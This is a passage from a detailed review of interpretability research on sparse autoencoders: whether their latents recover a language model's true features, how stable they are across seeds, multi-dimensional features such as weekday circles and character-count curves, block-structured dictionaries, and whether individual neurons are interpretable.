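In this example, no other method could have done better, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same vector. In a second example, which uses the three directions at 120 degrees, the encoder causes the error. The true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A search for the sparsest explanation would give 0.4, 0.2 and 0, but the autoencoder gives 0.3, 0 and 0, so it loses a feature that the search keeps. Language models have dozens of features active at once, which is far from extremely sparse, but features also interfere much less in thousands of dimensions than in a plane. The theorem therefore shows that autoencoders aren't guaranteed to recover the true features, but it doesn't predict how badly real ones do.

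Other training methods do have guarantees. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) adjusts each latent's offset during training to control how often it is active, and proves that this recovers every feature if the data are random sparse sums of a suitable kind. A practical version, tested on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, also gave more consistent latents than the standard methods. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) proves a recovery result for autoencoders with thresholds. Its dictionaries explained 99.9 percent of the variance on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, but only when the dictionary was large enough for the amount of data. This calls for caution, because a sufficiently large dictionary can rebuild a limited set of vectors without finding their real parts. The paper's stability score of 99.8 percent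 measures whether different combinations of latents remain distinguishable, not whether a second training run would find the same latents.

Artificial data can show how far practice falls short of the theorems. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 random directions, of which about 20 were active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and L0, and compared features with latents by the cosine between their directions, which is the dot product after scaling both to length 1 (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular). When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of vectors, explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9 percent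 of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were active on one vector in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four types of autoencoder explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the other three 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common. This test is hard because the vectors had only about 100 dimensions, which is what the compressed sensing formula k log(m/k) gives for 20 active features out of 3,200. The same formula gave 488 for a typical large dictionary in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, so real layers may be easier.

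The features had more room in Nelson and colleagues' artificial data, where 40 of 4,096 were active in 768 dimensions. Two runs of a standard TopK autoencoder still learned different directions, with an average cosine of 0.61 between matched directions. Nelson and colleagues then allowed negative strengths, which these data contained, penalized overlapping directions, and let the encoder refine its choice of latents over five steps. The average cosine rose to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, the same changes reduced the reconstruction error, but the average cosine fell from 0.81 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training. But the cosine could also have failed to rise because the activations are only partly sparse sums.

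### Different seeds, different latents

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the latents of the two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

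The two runs shared only 42 percent of their latents by this rule. The figure was 30 percent for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds, about 35 percent of the latents in a dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Latents found by more seeds had better descriptions on average, but some found by fewer seeds were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was matched with in the second run responded to characters inside longer words. A latent that appears in only one run could be an artefact or a real feature that the other runs had no room for. If a network has millions of rare features, each dictionary may contain a different selection of them.

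In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues provide evidence for a third possibility. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other runs had a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent in at most 5 percent.

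Switching off stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off unstable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were switched off to make up for their being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned word fragments more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones.

The main directions spanned by the unstable latents of one run nevertheless accounted well for those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same region of activation space but divide it up differently. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in one plane are hard to tell apart, and different sets of latents can reconstruct the same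 vectors.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2. The unstable latents there effectively spanned over 450 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. That is about 60 percent of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80 percent for the stable latents.

Lim and Dasari (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that latents with many close neighbours in their own dictionary are more likely to be stable. This seems to contradict the artificial example, where crowding made features unstable. Part of the effect may come from the matching, because a latent in a crowded region has more potential partners that could pass a cosine threshold.

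Seed dependence also varies with the type of autoencoder. With a ReLU and an L1 penalty, only 0.3 percent of Gerasimov and colleagues' latents were unstable, but this version explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK at similar sparsity. With more training, the unstable share for TopK levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens.

### Latents that split, absorb others or come apart

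If the dictionary's size determines which concepts get a latent, the latents can't all be basic units of the network. The first sign that size matters was splitting, as when one latent for San Francisco became eleven in a larger dictionary. In a related failure called absorption, a general latent doesn't activate on some inputs where its concept is clearly present.

Paulo and Belrose give the example of an autoencoder with one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". The word "lion" should activate both. But the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent by adding the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" direction and leaving the "starts with L" latent off. Someone who uses that latent to find words starting with L will miss "lion". Chanin and colleagues documented such cases in language models and concluded that changing the dictionary's size or sparsity doesn't solve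 the problem.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries are complete and whether their latents are basic. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace existing latents, but others improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

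"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents have parts by training a second sparse autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE approximates each latent's direction as a sum of a few more general directions. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The latents of a large dictionary were often combinations of latents from a smaller one.

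If a second autoencoder can split a dictionary's directions into smaller parts, that is strong evidence that the directions are related to one another, but weaker evidence that the network uses the smaller parts. A network could have a dedicated feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those of related features, and the second autoencoder would still find the components they share.

### Controls with random parts

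Another way to test whether latents reflect what a network has learned is to train sparse autoencoders on an untrained network. Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 using transformers with random weights, and automated methods still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. This is possible because an untrained transformer gives each token its own random starting vector, so a latent can respond reliably to a particular word.

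Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the control with GPT-2 and found that descriptions of latents from the random network could also score highly. But few of those latents reappeared with other seeds, while a large share of the trained network's latents did. Stability across seeds therefore distinguished the two networks more reliably than the ratings would have.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They froze the decoder directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The main tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents.

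| Test | Random baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability rating | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting labeled concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing single facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores are close enough that a good result on these tests can't show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. They are weaker evidence against the trained latents, because the third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that value, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in this model. The third version's encoder can also learn freely when each latent should be active, which is all that the interpretability rating tests.

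### Latents that never respond

Researchers who know the true features usually count one as recovered if some decoder direction is close to it. This checks the decoder, but the encoder determines when a latent is active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined both the decoder and the encoder, using a toy model with 8 dimensions to represent 32 artificial features. The model stored 22 of the features and dropped the 10 least important.

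Bal matched each of the 22 features to the nearest decoder direction, then switched off the matching latent. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 latents (9 percent) never responded when their feature was present, so switching them off had no effect. The same was true of 17 (77 percent) in a deliberately degraded one. The abstract describes the 77 percent as a share of features that met the usual standard for recovery, a cosine of 0.9, but it was calculated from all 22 matches, so some of the 17 may have been poor matches.

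In the well-trained autoencoder, the cause is a pair of features stored in opposite directions. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine, as is common, so a latent that points along the first feature also counts as a near-perfect match for the second. When the second feature is present, the latent's score is negative and the encoder sets it to zero. A researcher could not use this latent to detect the second feature, but could still steer the model towards it by pushing the latent in the negative direction. A rule that used the sign would reject such matches, so a flaw in the matching rule accounts for part of the 9 percent.

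Bal also used 83 concepts to audit a public autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only 7 concepts had a closely matching feature, and 1 of those 7 features never responded. Seven matches are too few to give a meaningful failure rate, but the one failure shows that the problem also occurs outside toy models.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that much of this evidence is compatible with a single true set of features. Their main result, the recovery principle, predicts that a dictionary too small to hold every feature will contain the most common atomic features, and that a larger one will keep these and add rarer ones.

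More precisely, with the features ranked from most to least often active, let T(m) be the sum of the frequencies of all features after the m-th. If a dictionary of size m has nearly the lowest possible error, it contains every feature whose frequency is at least C × T(m), for some constant C. The theorem assumes that the autoencoder uses the correct number of active latents and that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

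The guarantee is quite weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m, where m is the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 131,072, that is about 360 times an unknown constant. In simulations, far more features were recoverable. Korznikov and colleagues' test with unequal frequencies also fits the principle, because their autoencoders found the most common features first.

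To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the directions in the autoencoders with 4,096 latents matched a direction in each of the five larger autoencoders, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared the latents' activity instead, the figures were 60 and 66 percent for the two models.

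Between 26 and 59 percent of the directions matched between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components. Principal component analysis always gives the same result on the same data, so agreement between runs on the same data can't be enough to show that a direction is a unit of the network. Agreement across different data is more convincing.

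The theory also explains splitting. Suppose a network has features for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has only one latent, the best choice is roughly the direction for pets, which is active for both animals. With two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, the dictionary can have one latent for each feature, so one latent again covers all pets.

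Peng and colleagues found this pattern for words starting with "a". In a dictionary of 512 latents, the best latent for the letter responded to 96 percent of the test words starting with "ab". The figure fell to 24 percent with 2,048 latents and rose to 95 percent with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at a time, so excessive sparsity may cause much of the splitting. This result contradicts Chanin and colleagues' conclusion about absorption, although the two studies used different kinds of model.

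Related latents also became more distinct. The median cosine similarity between latents for different word beginnings fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072. Peng and colleagues predict that clusters such as the one around the Golden Gate Bridge would also disappear in a dictionary with enough latents active at once.

They describe the latents of small dictionaries as molecules. For instance, they decompose a latent that responds to "transform" into latents from their largest dictionary for the word itself, the Transformers films and electrical transformers. But this calculation uses the largest dictionary's latents as the atoms. Leask and colleagues instead decompose the latents of a large dictionary into those of a smaller one. Both calculations can succeed on the same directions, so neither can show which latents are basic.

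### Why the results differ

The studies compare different things, which makes their headline figures look more contradictory than they are.

| Study | Activations and dictionary size | What changed | Share of latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP block; 131,072 | Seed | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP block; 32,768 | Seed | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream; 16,384 | Seed | about 75% |
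| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models; 4,096 against larger ones | Dictionary size | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Two embedding models; 16,384 | Training texts | 26–59% |

Dictionary size probably matters most. The 70 percent of 4,096 latents that persist come to about 2,900, only 2 percent of the largest dictionary. They could all be real and stable while most of the other 128,000 change with the seed. Peng and colleagues find that more common latents are more likely to persist, and Paulo and Belrose find that the latents missing from every other run tend to be the rarest ones. Paulo and Belrose also see the overlap between seeds fall as dictionaries grow, whereas under the recovery principle, the number of stable features should rise. Both can happen if the number of stable latents grows more slowly than the dictionary.

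The type of model may contribute too. An embedding model gives one vector for a whole text and is trained to place similar texts close together. The other studies used a vector for every token, and many of those vectors carry grammar, punctuation or fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues' unstable latents were often of this kind. Features may also differ between embedding models. Only about 11,000 latents (8 percent) in the two largest dictionaries had similar activity across the two models, with a correlation of at least 0.7. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* predicts that different models share features, and this figure counts more heavily against stricter versions of that claim.

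Paulo and Belrose required agreement in both the encoder and the decoder, whereas the main figures in the other two studies use only decoder directions. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high decoder cosine doesn't show that two latents are active on the same tokens. When Nelson and colleagues compared two TopK runs on Pythia-160M, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 active latents were the same for a typical input. An overseer can therefore get different lists of active features from two dictionaries with similar decoder directions.

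None of these comparisons changes only the seed in a very large dictionary while tracking common and rare latents separately. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on residual streams next. If the most common latents in residual streams did not reappear with a new seed, even with enough training and the right number of latents active at a time, that would be strong evidence against the theory of atomic features.

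## Are the basic units single directions or multi-dimensional shapes?

The theory of atomic features, like most sparse autoencoders, gives each feature one direction and one number for its strength. This works for a property such as "is written in French", but less well for the day of the week. A line from Monday to Sunday puts those two days farthest apart, although Monday follows Sunday. Arranging the days in a circle keeps them adjacent, but it takes two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched language models for such multi-dimensional features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

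### When does a feature need several dimensions?

Any two one-dimensional features become a two-dimensional one if we write their strengths side by side, so a useful definition has to exclude such pairs. Engels and colleagues define a d-dimensional feature as a function that gives each input on which it is active a list f of d numbers. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits f into two shorter lists, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. Either a and b are statistically independent,

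p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

or the inputs fall into two separate groups, one of which has b = 0 throughout and so needs fewer dimensions. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in either way.

A place's position on a map reduces to two one-dimensional features because latitude and longitude are roughly independent. Dog breed also reduces to one-dimensional features if each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain each other under any rotation, and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

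Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a straight line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The weekdays in GPT-2 had a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.48, so nearly half the points still fit into one band. They acknowledge that their measures give only a degree of reducibility, which may be subjective.

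### Circles of days and months

To find candidate multi-dimensional features, they grouped the latents of a sparse autoencoder by the cosine similarity of their directions. They reasoned that an autoencoder would cover a two-dimensional feature with many latents that lie in the same plane and have similar directions. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group of latents at a time and plotted the principal components of the rebuilt vectors.

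In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups on a score that combines the two indexes. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured overall strength, which sets the circle's radius and makes the full shape closer to a cone.

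A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To check, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right. Mistral 7B got 31 weekday and 125 month questions right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right.

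They then trained a probe to read the position on the circle from the activation vector of the word "Monday" or "January". They moved the vector to the position of another day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, which removed other traces of the original word. In the early layers of Llama and Mistral, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector. When they placed the vector at arbitrary points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

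The plane found through the latents worked nearly as well as the probe's plane in layer 8 of Mistral. It also worked in layer 6, where the probe trained on layer 8 had no effect. The circle also has meaningful positions between the seven days. In Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies between Monday and Tuesday.

These experiments are strong evidence that the two models compute with the circles, but they cover only two closely related concepts. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Such shapes may be rare, they may need more than two dimensions, or the search may have missed them.

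### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published October 2025) gives a more detailed case from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released to the public. Much of the text used to train language models, such as old emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed width. Predicting a line break requires the number of characters in the current line, the width of the earlier lines, and the length of the next word. The model's input is a list of tokens that doesn't include their lengths.

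Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six principal components account for 95 percent of their variance. Like the bent wire from the start, the curve has a higher linear dimension (6) than intrinsic dimension (1). A linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which on its own could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a single direction.

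A curve can store 150 counts better than a straight line can, because vectors on a curve can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. On a line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart, or the largest counts would need very long vectors, which the model's normalization steps would shrink again.

The extra dimensions also let the model compare two counts. An attention head compares vectors through dot products. Some heads rotate the curve for the current count until it lines up with the curve for the line width, at a small offset, so the dot product is largest when the line is almost full. If the two counts were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no peak near the end of the line. The cosine similarity between matching points on the two curves is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterwards.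 One such head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed outputs of several heads with different offsets distinguish all the distances that matter.

When the researchers removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average vector for 42 with those for other counts. The predicted probability of a line break changed accordingly, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

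They also used their account to make the model fail. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but they also respond to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into an ordinary sentence disrupted the model's line-break prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect mostly came from code.

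The team first found the mechanism through latents. In a dictionary of 10 million, ten latents respond to overlapping ranges of the character count, such as 35–55 and 45–65. Two or three are active at a time, and together they rebuild the curve with only slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but the latents break a simple rotation into many interactions. Individual latents can also be hard to recognize. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, T-Tech's follow-up on open models, reports similar latents, whose automated descriptions often miss their role in counting.

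### A sum of subspaces

The sparse hypothesis needs only a small change to include such cases. For an activation vector h,

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ, where almost all of the f's are zero.

Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, and Vᵢ contains one direction for each number. The directions in Vᵢ span a subspace, and the possible values of fᵢ form a manifold within it, such as a circle or a twisted curve. If every list has length 1, this is the original formula.

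Engels and colleagues call this the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis. They require every feature to be irreducible and the subspaces to be nearly perpendicular. The activation vector is still a sum of directions, because a point in a plane is a sum of two directions. The new version adds that some directions form groups, and that the strengths within a group have meaning only in combination.

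### How an ordinary dictionary covers a circle

If points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, a standard sparse autoencoder needs at least three directions to reach them all, because its latents can't have negative strengths. Four directions are easier to picture: right, up, left and down. With these, the point at 30 degrees is 0.87 times "right" plus 0.5 times "up".

This reconstruction is exact, but the L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the strengths, which is 1.37. A fifth latent that points at 30 degrees could rebuild the same point with a strength of 1. Adding it lowers the loss, although four latents were already enough. The same is true of any other point that lies between two directions. With n evenly spaced directions and the best possible strengths, the average sum is

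tan(π/n) / (π/n).

This is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.006 for 24. Each latent covers its own short arc, and neighbouring latents have similar directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on a circle and found this kind of tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents.

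A limit on the number of active latents can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose the activation vector for a feature has length t and can point anywhere within some patch of a d-dimensional subspace, but only k latents may be active for it, with k smaller than d. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the number of latents needed to keep the error below ε grows at least in proportion to

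(t/ε)^((d−k)/k).

With one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this bound for a circle and multiplies it by 32 for a six-dimensional feature. The curve of character counts also spans six dimensions, but it is an easier case because the curve itself is one-dimensional.

### Spending latents on common shapes

If tiling a common manifold always lowers the loss a little further, a larger dictionary may add latents there instead of finding rarer features. Michaud and colleagues write the total loss as

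p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where pᵢ is the frequency of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents devoted to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it is active. For a feature that is simply on or off, one latent does all the work. The next latent then goes to the next most common feature, and N latents find N features. For a manifold, each additional latent helps a little.

In one model of how dictionaries scale, the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of latents used for that feature. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the total number of latents. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many latents yield only 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold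 and all the others were either on or off. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, because nearly all the remaining latents were used for the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real dictionaries have this problem, since nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of the features. On artificial manifolds, the result depended on geometry, and the autoencoders used thousands of latents on some of them. But when the points' distance from the origin also varied, from 0.5 to 2, the autoencoders didn't tile the manifold, and the loss soon levelled off.

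A likely reason is that a latent needs a negative offset to respond to only a narrow arc, and a given offset suits only one distance from the origin. With an offset of −0.9, a latent responds within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1 and within 63 degrees at distance 2, but not at all at distance 0.5. Language models may well have features whose distance from the origin varies, since the weekday circle in GPT-2 varies in radius. The dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only about ten of its 10 million latents for the character count. These two findings suggest that the problem may be mild in practice, though they concern only two manifolds.

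### Capture, shattering and dilution

A dictionary can also reconstruct a manifold well without making it easy to recognize. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases. In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and is active at every point. In shattering, different latents are active in different regions, with little overlap. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group is enough to capture the manifold.

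Bhalla and colleagues built a test from 48 synthetic shapes in a 128-dimensional space: six each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. Each data point was a sum of points on a few of these shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and varied the number that could be active. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four active latents. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted.

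One study of Llama 3.1 8B examined concepts such as temperature, color and the day of the week. It trained five types of autoencoder and kept only those that explained over 85 percent of the variance. On average, rebuilding a manifold took far more latents than its subspace has dimensions, which puts these dictionaries in the dilution regime. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

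The shapes can still be recovered after training, from the pattern of which latents are active together. Write sᵢ = 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The terms hᵢ account for how often each latent is active on its own, so Jᵢⱼ reflects the direct connection between two latents. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they cover different parts of a shape. A large value of either sign suggests that they belong to the same manifold.

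Grouping latents in this way recovered all eight types of synthetic shape, even outside the capture regime. In Llama, it recovered manifolds for temperature, color and political bias, and an unexpected one for the imprecision of scientific measurements. On three known manifolds, the Ising model and a simpler measure of joint activity worked, but grouping by cosine similarity failed. This comparison doesn't settle which method is better, because it used only three latents per manifold and cosine similarity had found the weekdays in GPT-2. Bhalla and colleagues consider recovering manifolds by grouping latents a workaround, because latents that contribute to several manifolds blur the groups.

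They also suggest that manifolds explain why dictionaries change with the random seed, much as in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial example with 20 features in one plane.

### Dictionaries made of blocks

A more direct remedy is to build the dictionary from subspaces. Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware autoencoder, SASA, arranges its latents in blocks. For each block it computes a vector of a few numbers, which can be positive or negative, and it keeps only the blocks whose vectors have the largest norms. The sparsity limit applies to the number of active blocks, so a block counts the same whether it uses one direction or several. An added penalty discourages each block from using more dimensions than it needs.

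The SASA model trained for GPT-2 had 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active at a time. The baselines were three types of ordinary autoencoder with the same number of directions and up to 120 active latents.

| Test on GPT-2 | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption of first-letter latents (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
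| Automated interpretability rating | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA's blocks keep related values together, but they reconstruct the activations less accurately and are harder to describe in a phrase. The test on family members probably favors the blocks, because Dalili and Mahdavi chose the block, or up to six latents, that best detected each family as a whole. A latent that responds equally to every weekday meets that criterion well but doesn't distinguish between the days.

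In Mistral 7B, one block contained the complete ring of months. In prompts that called for a month, removing a month block's subspace from the activation vector lowered the probability that the model would name one from 86 to 41 percent. Adding the block's steering vector to other prompts raised that probability from 6 to 79 percent, while other blocks had little effect. Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that when only one feature is present, the best solution puts it into a single block. It is still an open question whether the encoder picks the right blocks when several features are active.

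In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector in an image model. Much of the total goes to listing which latents are active. Choosing 64 of 32,768 latents takes about 664 bits, but if the latents are grouped in blocks of four, choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes only about 164. Larger blocks need more numbers per block, which offsets some of this reduction. In DINOv3, a recent image model, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Even blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

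They also re-examined a well-known group of neurons in the older image network InceptionV1, each of which detects curves at certain orientations. A single block represented all the orientations as one closed loop, which ordinary latents had split into separate arcs, as the neurons do.

### Does the arrangement need its own explanation?

Jake Mendel of Apollo Research argued in 2024 that superposition would be an incomplete account of activations even if dictionaries were perfect. In plain superposition, directions overlap only because there are too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular, so it shouldn't matter which features are neighbours. Given a complete list of features and their descriptions, assigning each feature a random, nearly perpendicular direction should then produce an equally usable activation space. But the weekdays lie on a circle in the right order, and latents for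 related concepts point in similar directions. If later layers rely on this arrangement, the list omits something that the model uses. Adding the dictionary's learned directions to the list would reproduce the arrangement without explaining it.

The objection applies mainly to the simplest version of superposition. Elhage and colleagues had already found in their 2022 paper on toy models that correlated features distort the regular shapes, and they wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory of this effect.

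Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) partly explain why features form shapes such as circles in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a small ReLU autoencoder to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. The directions for the months formed a circle, although the network never had to calculate with them. January appears in the same passages as December and February more often than with August, and the arrangement of the directions reflects this. Features that occur together can strengthen each other's readings, so placing them close together can help a network with few dimensions. The clusters of related words weakened when the network had more dimensions, but returned when training penalized large weights.

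Correlations between features don't explain every shape. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so there were no correlations to copy, yet the network arranged the cities as a map because the task required two coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only those two dimensions, and to 22 percent when they removed only those two. They therefore propose checking whether a shape reflects which features occur together or a quantity the network uses in its calculations.

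The calendar circles may be both, since word statistics could have produced them and the interventions show that Llama and Mistral use them for arithmetic. The character count looks more like the map, because a token has only one position in its line, so two counts never occur together. If clusters such as the one around the Golden Gate Bridge disappear in better dictionaries, as Peng and colleagues predict, part of the structure that Mendel wants explained comes from the dictionaries rather than the model. The weekday circle would remain, because it also appears in the activation vectors without any dictionary.

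## Are individual neurons already sparse and interpretable?

Sparse autoencoders replace a network's own units with trained ones. Researchers turned to them partly because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, the rater could form no hypothesis about the median neuron of a one-layer model. That same year, a project at OpenAI used a language model to write explanations of individual neurons. Cammarata, who started the project, said that only about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

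One advantage of neurons over latents is that they are part of the network, so they can't be artefacts of a second training run. Their output vectors, weighted by their activations, also sum to an MLP block's contribution to the residual stream with no reconstruction error. Since November 2025, several groups have argued that the field gave up on neurons too early.

### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of units that accounts for how a model performs a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits made of MLP neurons. Their method uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects the model's answer. The research lab Transluce first published the work in November 2025.

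The simplest such estimate multiplies a neuron's activation by the slope of the answer's score with respect to that activation. If the activation is 3 and the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, switching the neuron off should lower the score by about 0.6. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all neurons, which is much faster than switching off hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time.

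One of the tests was a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "the keys to the cabinet", for example, with "are" and not "is". About a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control the model's behavior. Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents.

This result shows how many neurons matter for one decision, but not what those neurons do on other inputs. A neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" could also respond to text about chemistry and tax law, and the circuit would be just as small.

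### The classic examples, reread

Cammarata's October 2026 essay addresses the second problem, whether each neuron has a coherent meaning. If features share neurons only because this saves space, any features that rarely occur together can share one, so the combinations should look arbitrary. Cammarata argues that most combinations are of related things.

His first example is the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay.

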